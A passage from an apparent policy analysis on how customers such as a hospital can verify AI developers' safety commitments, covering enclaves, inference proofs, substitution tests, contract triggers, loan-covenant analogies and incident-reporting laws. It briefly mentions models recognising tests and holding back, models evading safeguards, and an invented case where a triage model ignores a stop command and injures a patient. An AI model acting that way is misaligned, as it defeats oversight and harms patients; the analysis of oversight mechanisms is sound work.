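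A developer that can accept weaker evidence has a much faster option. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one answer from a model with 7 billion parameters. The lighter method commits to the whole calculation in under 6 milliseconds, then reveals a small part of it, including some of the weights. A single check can easily miss a substituted model, but repeated checks are more likely to catch it. If each check had a 10% chance of exposing the substitute, 50 independent checks would have a 99.5% chance.

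Unlike an enclave, these proofs do not hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model to produce the proof. They also cover the answers but not the grading, so if pharmacists do the grading, the hospital still has to trust the pharmacists.

### Comparing answers from outside

The hospital can look for a substituted model without any proof from the developer if it has a reference, meaning a recorded sample of the tested model's answers. Anyone can record one for a model with public weights. If the weights are secret, the evaluator has to record the sample at the time of the test, with the same settings that the hospital uses.

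Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Their method checks whether two sets of answers to the same prompts differ more than two sets from one model would. With an average of ten answers per prompt, it had a median detection rate of about 77% across a range of alterations. When they tested 31 services from companies that host Meta's open Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match the reference.

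The hospital could apply the same logic with a few lines of code. The code would mix the hospital's answers with the reference answers, split them at random into two groups, and measure how different the groups are. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much difference chance alone produces. If the difference between the original two sets is larger than 95% of the random ones, the hospital has reason to suspect another model, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

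The number of answers it needs depends on how much the models differ. Take a borderline question to which the tested model replies "ask a pharmacist" with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, while the service does so with probability *p*<sub>2</sub>. To have an 80% chance of noticing, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs roughly this many answers from each:

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

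If the tested model gives that reply 60% of the time and a cheaper substitute gives it 50% of the time, the hospital needs about 385 answers from each to tell them apart. If the developer sends only one request in five to the substitute, the service as a whole gives the reply 58% of the time, and the hospital needs about 9,500 answers each from the tested model and the service. Cai and colleagues, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), likewise found that partial substitution and subtle alterations are hard to detect from text alone.

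Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that ran the test every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would have a 46% chance of at least one in a year. Lowering the risk to 0.1% per test cuts that chance to about 1% but raises the number of answers needed from 385 to about 840.

A developer that recognized the repeated questions could answer them with the tested model and everything else with the cheaper one. The hospital can make this harder by spreading the questions over several weeks and mixing them with real ones. It can't do much about mismatches that have harmless causes. Epoch AI found that the same model file can give different results on different hosts, so a mismatch justifies an inquiry but does not show that the developer broke its promise.

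An evaluator with access to the tested file can get stronger evidence by re-running the hospital's real questions on it. The hospital keeps its own record of the original answers, so the developer cannot alter them later. The main difficulty is that a model can give two different answers to one question when its processors add the same numbers in a different order. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg, a researcher at Harvard, presented a prototype that overcomes such problems. If the evaluator could reliably recognize an answer from another model, re-running 200 random questions would have a 98% chance of catching a developer that used a substitute for 2% of requests.

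### Which methods are ready

Researchers have asked the same question about international agreements on AI, a harder case in which the party under inspection is a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research and development. They expected simple enclave evaluations to be available soon, which the Gemini pilot has borne out, but doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

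To resist such attacks, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a case with a second processor that monitors it. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In May 2026, researchers at the workshop were still presenting ways to detect tampering.

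Views on zero-knowledge proofs have changed more. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent policy analyses described them as promising but impractical for the largest models. Those analyses concerned proofs about training, which takes far more computing than answering a question. FlashProve has since produced proofs for the answers of a model about 30 times the size of zkLLM's.

| Method | What the hospital still has to trust | State of the method in late 2026 |
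|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The chipmaker, the cloud company and any code nobody could inspect | A pilot on a model that runs on one processor |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof software and the mathematics behind it | Working prototypes for open models |
| Re-running answers | The evaluator with access | A prototype |
| Comparing answers from outside | The reference sample | Usable now, but weak against small or partial changes |

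Deeper tests inside an enclave are further off. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a design that would let evaluators study a model's internal calculations there without seeing the raw weights. It calls the underlying enclave technology production-ready, but developers would still have to build and test the part evaluators need.

The hospital faces an easier problem than a government because its supplier might cut corners to save money, but is unlikely to take a chip apart in a laboratory to steal a signing key. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace advanced technology. An inspector can count chips in a data center today, and whistleblowers can report false claims. For the hospital, a trusted embedded evaluator who checks the test records could likewise replace an attestation.

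### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof confirms that the model gave the answers, even if the questions were too easy, the testers stopped too soon, or the model recognized the test and held back. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests robust against developers who train models to underperform is a very difficult open problem. Their sealed chips might be able to show that no such training took place, but doing this without exposing the developer's methods would also be very difficult.

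Finally, a hash identifies only one file, so it can't be used to learn about any others the developer has. This hardly matters to the hospital, which cares only about the model its nurses use, but it matters a great deal to a regulator that relies on a promise not to build anything more dangerous. To check that promise, inspectors would have to find all of the developer's AI chips, verify a record of what each had been doing, and show that too little time was left to train another model. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because a developer could spread the training over many small data centers.

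### Wording that makes proof an obligation

Anthropic's commitment shows how much the wording matters. The workshop summary quotes the company's public promise to develop a "prototype of provable inference" that would tie outputs to specific weights. In an October 19 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic reported that it had met this goal with a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It also reported that it had begun signing all its internal token traffic, which had exposed one rare, harmless fault.

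By that account, Anthropic did what it promised, and the work may help protect its customers from tampering. But Anthropic promised only to build a prototype, not to give customers proofs, and outsiders cannot inspect the prototype to confirm that it works. They can inspect FlashProve, which Anthropic published two weeks later, but the demonstration used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rather than one of Anthropic's own models.

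The hospital's contract should instead specify what the developer must hand over. The clause on the test could read: "The evaluator runs the test in a secure enclave. The attestation lists the hashes of the model file, the filters, the system prompt and the question file. The developer gives the customer the attestation with the result. A result without a matching attestation does not count as a pass."

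A separate clause has to cover the service the customer uses: "The developer answers the customer's requests only from enclaves that attest to the tested model file, filters and system prompt. The customer may request a fresh attestation at any time and may choose who checks it." The contract should also exclude attestations from hardware with a known, unrepaired security flaw, since an attacker who has extracted a chip's key can sign false attestations.

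A developer whose model is too large for an enclave can't accept these terms, and a small hospital may not be able to insist on them. A less demanding clause could read: "Each month the customer picks 200 of its recorded questions at random and removes any names. An evaluator with access to the tested model file re-runs the questions and tells the customer how many of the original answers that file could not have produced." The evaluator should use the same settings as the original service, or harmless differences could make it look as if another model had been substituted.

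In a public safety policy, the equivalent promise must be one that any customer can try out: "From July 1, 2027, a customer may request proof that an answer came from a model whose hash the company has published, for up to 100 answers a month. The company publishes the software that checks these proofs." The monthly limit is needed because each proof currently takes far more computing than the answer.

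## What result obliges the developer to act

Even with proof that the right model took the right test, the contract must specify what the developer has to do if the model gave, say, 26 dangerous answers, six more than the limit. The hospital's original clause says the developer will repair the model "if it fails", but the developer decides what counts as a failure and when the repair is finished.

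### Four kinds of trigger

The duty to act can depend on a measured score, an expert judgement, an event or a forecast.

| Trigger | Possible wording | What the hospital could prove | What it could not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | "More than 20 dangerous answers in 3,000" | The score, from an attestation or the evaluator's signed report | That the questions were good ones |
| Judgement | "Two of three named pharmacists conclude that the model is unsafe for nurses to use" | That the pharmacists signed the conclusion | That they were right |
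| Event | "A nurse receives a dangerous answer, or the hash of the model file changes" | The answer, from its own records, and the new hash, from an attestation | Accidents inside the developer's offices |
| Forecast | "The developer expects its next model to exceed the limit" | That the developer published a forecast | What the developer really expects |

A score works best as a trigger when the tester can count it directly. Anthropic's threshold for AI speeding up its own progress is double the earlier rate, and Anthropic can only estimate that rate. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a factor of 1.97. If that estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the true factor would have roughly a 46% chance of being above two. A promise to act "if the estimate exceeds two" would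 still require nothing, whereas a promise to act "unless the developer can rule out a factor of two with 90% confidence" would require action at any estimate above about 1.6.

Expert judgement can cover dangers that no test captures, but it can't trigger the developer's duty if the expert never gives an opinion, so the contract needs a date by which the pharmacists must report. A developer can also tie its duty to an easier judgement. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model was below the threshold but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Outsiders can also dispute whether a model is clearly more capable, but they have much more evidence for judging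 that.

An event trigger often comes too late, since the patient may already have taken the wrong dose. A forecast can come early enough, but one wrong forecast doesn't show that the developer was dishonest. A long record is more informative. Suppose a developer makes ten forecasts, each giving a 30% chance of crossing some limit, and crosses it seven times or more. If the forecasts were honest, well calibrated and independent, that would happen only about 1% of the time. At one forecast a quarter, though, ten forecasts take two and a half years.

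### What three companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely mainly on their own judgement in their safety policies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 covers the automation of AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers cyberattacks, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains how OpenAI makes decisions under it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for faster AI research that resembles Anthropic's.

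| | Anthropic: automated AI research | OpenAI: cyberattacks | Google DeepMind: faster AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for action | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" double the rate of progress, plausibly because of AI | "Critical": a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help | AI use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
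| Who decides | The company; its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides | The company; an "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk |
| Action | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks, during development as well as before release | A safety case and internal approval before release or high-risk internal use, plus tighter security |
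| Exceptions | It owes a delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors | It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | It may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches the security of similar models |
| Who may amend | The board, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI, which calls the framework a "living document" | Google, whose "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review each new version |

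Anthropic defines its threshold most exactly, as a doubling in which one year brings as much progress as the baseline rate would produce in two. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling would mean an 81-fold improvement. The baseline has to include the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic must also judge whether AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and whether the trend is likely to accelerate further, and neither question can be settled with a test score.

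Google DeepMind's threshold applies only after progress has sped up. For earlier warning, the company sets "alert thresholds" below the main one. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company studies how close the danger is and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the main threshold and the risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. Moving it may be reasonable after a false alarm, but an outsider who sees no announcement cannot tell whether the threshold was reached and then moved, or never reached. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls the new governance section thin and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

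All three companies make exceptions that depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic reasons that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But a counterparty can hardly check an exception that depends on other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own competitor clauses apply.

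METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives an undated count of twelve policies with terms for updating the policy and only eight with conditions for halting development.

### Anthropic acts on a forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the disclosure is about where the company's research is heading.

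Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count toward the threshold. A benchmark measures a finished model, so by the time scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. In a November 2 version of the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward. If the threshold required observed results, Anthropic could make the same mistake again.

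The prospectus shows that Anthropic made the determination, but outsiders can't assess the basis for it. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Two days after the filing, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The determination's practical effect is also unclear. Anthropic had already started some of the measures it planned for this threshold. It launched its ambitious security research projects by April, and in October it marked its work on attacking its own safeguards as complete. The policy sets no deadline for the remaining measures once Anthropic meets the threshold, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

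The determination also did not automatically require a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund contrast the February 2026 rewrite with the earlier policy, under which Anthropic committed to pause if it lacked the required protections. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if its competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

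Another gap arises because the threshold applies to a company, while the duties apply to a model. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to build, it could argue that no existing model is highly capable and that the duty does not yet apply. Anthropic has arranged outside reviews anyway, but a customer relying on the duty would want it to start on the date Anthropic determines that it has crossed the threshold.

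A forecast trigger could read: "If the developer expects to reach the threshold within 12 months, it records the expected figure, the date and its reasons, and completes the listed measures within 90 days. On the forecast date, it publishes what happened." Outsiders could then check whether the developer completed the measures on time, even if they couldn't yet judge the forecast.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

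OpenAI acted without having confirmed that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had Critical cyber capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule them out, a conclusion it had reached the night before from several days of test results and expert assessments. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security controls more heavily and tightening its internal handling of the model.

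OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved versions and monitoring of its tool use.

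The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model but requires it to minimize the risks sufficiently, first during development and then before release. The August measures address the risks during development, and the September protections address those of release. Two days is a short gap between confirming a new level of danger and releasing the model to the public, but OpenAI had already been preparing for at least 25 days.

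Outsiders can check this sequence of dates and announcements, but not whether the safeguards were sufficient, because OpenAI set no public score for that and made the decision itself. The UK institute's December test is strong evidence that the Critical rating, and so the trigger, applied to both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Because the testers had switched the safeguards off, the test provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's response was adequate. A better commitment would require a model rated Critical to pass a second test, with the safeguards on, before release.

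### What the hospital can demand

The least disruptive remedy is a delay. If a new model fails its test before launch, the developer keeps the hospital on the version that passed, and the hospital can confirm this from the attestation. Outsiders can see a delayed public release just as easily, but it is harder for them to see whether the company has delayed using a model internally. This is a serious weakness if the danger comes from internal use.

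The developer can restrict a model already in service, for instance by blocking all questions about doses for patients with kidney disease. The hospital could check the block in minutes by asking a few such questions. Adding safeguards instead, such as a second filter, would let nurses keep more of the service. The hospital can verify that the filter exists, but it would need a new test to find out how many dangerous answers still get through.

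Withdrawing the model stops the dangerous answers, but nurses would then have to draft every reply themselves, and slower replies can also harm patients. Returning to an older version that passed the test is often better, so the contract should require the developer to keep one available.

The hospital usually wants repair most, but repair is harder to verify than restriction or withdrawal. The contract can require the developer to restrict the model immediately, repair it by a deadline and withdraw it if the repair fails.

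### When a repair is finished

A developer that promises only to "remediate" a fault can always say the work is still under way. A deadline removes that excuse, but the developer could still make a small change on the last day and declare the fault repaired, so the hospital also needs a test that determines whether the fault is fixed.

Suppose 20 of the 26 dangerous answers went to patients with kidney disease, who sent 300 of the 3,000 test messages. The developer could train the model on safe answers to those 20 messages and run the same test again. The model would then pass with six failures, but it might still give dangerous answers to about 7% of new questions about kidney disease.

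The evaluator should therefore write new questions and concentrate them on the fault. One suitable closing test would use 600 new messages about kidney disease and allow at most two dangerous answers. A well-repaired model that failed 0.1% of the time on this subject would pass the test about 98% of the time. A model that still failed 1% of the time would pass only about 6% of the time, or about 12% if the developer had two attempts. The unrepaired model would almost never pass.

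The developer could also pass without a real repair by making the model reply "ask a pharmacist" to every message, since it would then never give a dangerous dose. The closing test should therefore include routine questions that pharmacists consider safe to answer, and the repaired model should answer nearly as many of them as it did before the repair. Running the full test again would also show whether the repair had damaged the model's answers on other subjects.

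The clause could read: "Within two business days of a failed test, the developer blocks answers on the affected subject. Within 30 days, the developer repairs the model and the evaluator runs the closing test on questions the developer has not seen. If the model fails twice, or does not pass the closing test within those 30 days, the developer returns the customer to the last version that passed."

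One of Anthropic's goals has much of this structure. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records Anthropic's February promise to build an internal method for defeating its filters against chemical and biological weapons. By January 1, 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic compared the two, using bounties run between April and September, and marked the goal complete on October 6. The date and the comparison make this a far better commitment than "improve our testing". But the comparison depended on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which Anthropic judged itself.

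A repair can also stop working after the closing test. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to keep checking whether corrective measures still work and to investigate again after a serious incident or a material change. They would make one senior employee formally accountable for the developer's response and have unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body.

### How lenders monitor borrowers

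A commercial lender can't watch every day how a company spends its money, so the loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises about the borrower's conduct and finances. Some covenants give the lender rights well before the borrower misses a payment.

A company might borrow $50 million and promise to keep its debt at or below four times its yearly earnings. With earnings of $14 million, the ratio is about 3.6. If earnings fall to $12 million, the ratio rises to about 4.2 and the company is in breach, even if it has made every payment on time. The lender can then negotiate while the company still has money.

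In lending, a maintenance covenant requires the borrower to meet the ratio on regular dates, often every quarter. An incurrence covenant applies only when the borrower takes a particular step, such as borrowing more or paying a dividend. The hospital's six-monthly tests work like a maintenance covenant, and its re-tests after a material change work like an incurrence covenant.

The borrower usually sends its accounts with a compliance certificate. In it, a senior finance officer shows how the company calculated the ratio and either confirms that there is no known default or describes one. The developer's head of safety could sign a similar certificate each quarter, listing the hash of the model in service, the latest test score, every material change and any trigger the developer knows it has met. A developer that wanted to ignore a trigger would then have to sign a false statement, and that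 is much easier to prove than poor judgement.

Loan agreements also treat some breaches more strictly than others. Borrowers often get a cure period of about 30 days for something like a late document, but only a few days, or none, for a missed payment. Some agreements let the borrower's owners cure a breach of a financial ratio by putting new money into the company. In the hospital's contract, the developer could have ten business days to deliver a late report but no cure period for putting an untested model into service.

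Lenders can also waive a breach. When several banks share a loan, those holding more than half of it can usually waive breaches of most covenants, often in return for a fee or stricter terms. The 200 hospitals using the model could likewise vote on waivers. Each waiver should be in writing and include a reason and an expiry date, so that a one-month exception does not become permanent.

A lender that waives a covenant mostly risks its own money, but a hospital would be waiving a protection for its patients, who may never learn of the waiver. The contract should therefore not allow waivers for faults likely to cause serious injury.

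A borrower that cures a breach by repaying $2 million of its debt owes less, and the ratio in the example falls to exactly four, but a developer can improve its score by training the model on the failed questions without making it safer. Lenders also have accounting standards and professional auditors, while AI evaluators have no equivalent settled rules. And a developer can replace its model overnight, long before the next quarterly certificate.

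Someone who relies on a public safety policy is in an even weaker position because they have no loan to call in or fee to withhold. Even lenders competing for business have agreed to do without maintenance covenants, and many large corporate loans now have none. Hospitals competing for early access to a popular model could likewise agree to do without similar commitments from its developer.

### How much discretion to leave

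Developers can fairly object that automatic triggers would sometimes act against a model that meets the commitment. A model that fails 0.5% of prompts, half the permitted rate, still fails the 3,000-prompt test about 8% of the time. With a full test every six months, it has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm in three years. If every failure meant withdrawal, nurses would probably lose a good tool to a false alarm at some point.

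The hospital can largely avoid this problem by requiring two failures before withdrawal. After the first, the developer adds a temporary restriction and the evaluator repeats the test with new questions. A model with a 0.5% failure rate, half the permitted limit, would fail both tests only about 0.6% of the time, while a model at the 1% limit would fail both about 93% of the time.

Thresholds also become outdated. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In its first-year review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to show that its models were far enough from the threshold, because those tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. The explanation is plausible, since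 rushed tests can miss abilities, but doubling the interval after missing a deadline leaves outsiders unsure whether the company will keep to the new one.

Anthropic has had to revise the replacement wording too, changing its definition of the AI research threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A customer that insisted on a fixed number in 2023 might now be enforcing the wrong threshold.

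Some discretion is therefore unavoidable, but the developer can accept limits on its use. The first is to give written reasons at the time of the decision: "If the developer decides that a trigger does not apply, it records the evidence, the names of those who decided and any disagreement, and sends the record to the evaluator." A later reviewer can see what the developer knew when it decided, rather than rely on an explanation written after an accident.

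The value of an outside review depends on its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers of a review under those terms have to depend on the developer's restraint. The reviewers expect different terms in future. Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. That review does not assess whether the decisions were right, so a developer could make a wrong decision carefully, document it well, and still pass.

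Finally, a developer should not be able to change a trigger after reaching it. Anthropic's policy lets it publish an amendment, with a log of the differences, on the day the amendment takes effect, so outsiders can see the change but have no time to object before it applies. The July revision took effect on July 8, one week before the date of the models that METR thought might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic timed the revision to affect that assessment, but with a waiting period, readers would not have had to wonder whether it did.

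Loan agreements often handle a similar problem by requiring ratios to be calculated under the old accounting rules until both sides agree on a change. The hospital's contract could read: "A looser threshold applies only to tests that begin at least 60 days after the developer publishes it. A threshold already met stays met. A stricter threshold may apply at once." A developer can also change a test without erasing its history. After OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September, it noted the date in GPT-6 Astra's documentation and put the results from the new versions in an appendix (OpenAI, 2026).

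If the hospital's contract refers to the developer's public safety policy, it should name the version, such as "version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026". Otherwise the developer might be able to change what it owes the hospital by editing its own website.

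## What notice is owed, to whom and how fast

Writing "version 3.4" into the contract helps the hospital only if it hears when the developer replaces that version. The hospital needs notice before the model changes, after the model fails a test and after an incident, because it may never learn about these on its own. It also needs notice when the developer's safety policy changes.

### Four occasions for notice

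The developer has to give notice of a new model early enough for the hospital to test it. If the developer announces a change on the day it happens, the nurses will find the faults while using the model.

The hospital needs to know about a failed test quickly, because nurses may be sending out the affected answers that same day. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to send every result, pass or fail, to the hospital and the developer at the same time, so that the developer can't hold back a bad one. The developer may reasonably want time to look for grading errors, so the contract can let the evaluator mark a result as provisional for five business days while the developer blocks answers on the affected subject.

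After an incident, the developer can know things that no single customer does. Suppose a fault produces one dangerous answer in 10,000, and each of 200 hospitals sends 1,000 questions a month. One hospital would see the fault about once every ten months and might dismiss it as a fluke. If every hospital reported its cases, the developer would hear of about 20 a month. The contract should require the developer to tell every customer about a serious incident at any of them, with names removed.

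The public often learns of a policy change only afterwards. California gives developers 30 days to publish changes to their safety frameworks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, so a reader could rely on an outdated threshold for a month. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice send an updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, but this doesn't notify their customers. The hospital needs notice before a change takes effect.

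### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California's law is already in force. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the Code covers the most capable general-purpose models.

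| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | What starts the clock | What customers and the public learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Discovering the incident | No notice to customers; the state publishes anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | No notice to customers |
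| Illinois, SB 315 | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours, to law enforcement or a public safety authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Learning of the incident | No notice to customers |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the incident, with a duty to report immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely | No notice to customers under this article |
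| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 15 days for serious harm to health; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware that the model was involved | No notice to customers |

California's deadlines appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York's in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The wording for Illinois's deadline comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so the parties should check whether Article 73 applies to their product yet.

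The hospital would not receive a copy of the report under any of these duties. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Sidley's copy of the bill shows. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A separate article of the EU AI Act does more for customers. It requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements to correct the problem and, where applicable, inform the organizations using it.

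Even with a leaked report, the hospital might not be able to tell whether its nurses use the model involved, because the report doesn't have to include the model version. The required contents in California, as Counsel Stack reproduces them, are the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives the same list for New York.

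The state laws also cover few of the events that worry a hospital. California's list includes serious harm from tampering with a model, a catastrophe, an injury after the developer loses control of a model, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. An ordinary wrong dose that injures one patient fits none of these. The contract therefore needs its own definition of a reportable event, such as "any answer that a pharmacist judges likely to cause serious injury, whether or not a patient followed it".

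### The word that starts the clock

Two rules that allow the same amount of time for reporting can require reports weeks apart if they count that time from different events. In this invented case, a model triages patients in an emergency department, a use that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk. The comparison assumes that all five rules apply.

- **March 1:** The model ignores a command to stop and keeps reordering the queue. One patient waits too long and is seriously injured.
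- **March 4:** The hospital tells the developer about the injury and mentions that the model was sorting the patients.
- **March 9:** One of the developer's engineers finds the ignored command in the logs.
- **March 20:** The developer's incident committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | March 4, or March 9 if "learning of" the incident means learning that the developer had lost control | March 7 or March 12 |
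| New York | March 9, when the facts support a reasonable belief | March 12 |
| California | March 9, or March 20 if "discovering" the incident means reaching a conclusion about it | March 24 or April 4 |
| Article 73 | March 4, when the developer becomes aware of the injury | Immediately after the engineer's finding on March 9, and by March 19 at the latest |
| EU Code | March 4, when the developer learns that the model was involved | March 19 |

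If the patient had died, both EU deadlines would have been March 14. If the model was still endangering patients when the engineer found the ignored command, California and Illinois would have required a warning to a public authority by March 10.

In a December 2025 memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor described a deadline of 72 hours from the developer's determination that an incident had occurred. Under that rule, the deadline in the example would have been March 23, and a committee could have delayed the report indefinitely by postponing its meeting. The amended law prevents this by adding "reasonable belief" as an alternative starting point, because an investigator can use the engineer's log entry to show what the developer knew on March 9.

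A deadline counted from the accident would be easiest for the hospital to check, because it knows the date. But 72 hours from the accident on March 1 is March 4, the day the developer first heard about it. Counting from when the developer "becomes aware" is fairer, though the parties could dispute whether a support employee's knowledge counts as the company's.

The hospital can avoid much of that dispute by starting the notice period when a report arrives: "The developer notifies all customers within 72 hours after a report of a serious incident reaches its incident address, or after its own monitoring records one, whichever comes first." The hospital can prove when it sent its report, but only someone with access to the developer's records can check whether or when the monitoring recorded an incident.

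A developer may know very little after 72 hours. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and the Code calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The hospital could likewise ask for the date, the model version and the type of harm within 72 hours, and for the cause within 30 days.

### The US government's AI clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, set notice terms for AI suppliers in clause GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

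The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover models that contractors use only internally. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. A hospital's contract needs a similar provision, because the standard terms might otherwise let the developer change the model without notice.

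The best-known provision gives the buyer time with a new model before losing access to the old one. The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to "use reasonable effort" to provide access to both models for at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava (2026) reports in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final clause keeps both periods, and points out that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee.

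Thirty days may be barely enough for the hospital, because grading the full test takes 100 hours, or almost five hours per working day. In a 15-day window, the pharmacists would need to grade for about nine hours a day. The shorter test of 300 prompts would take only ten hours to grade.

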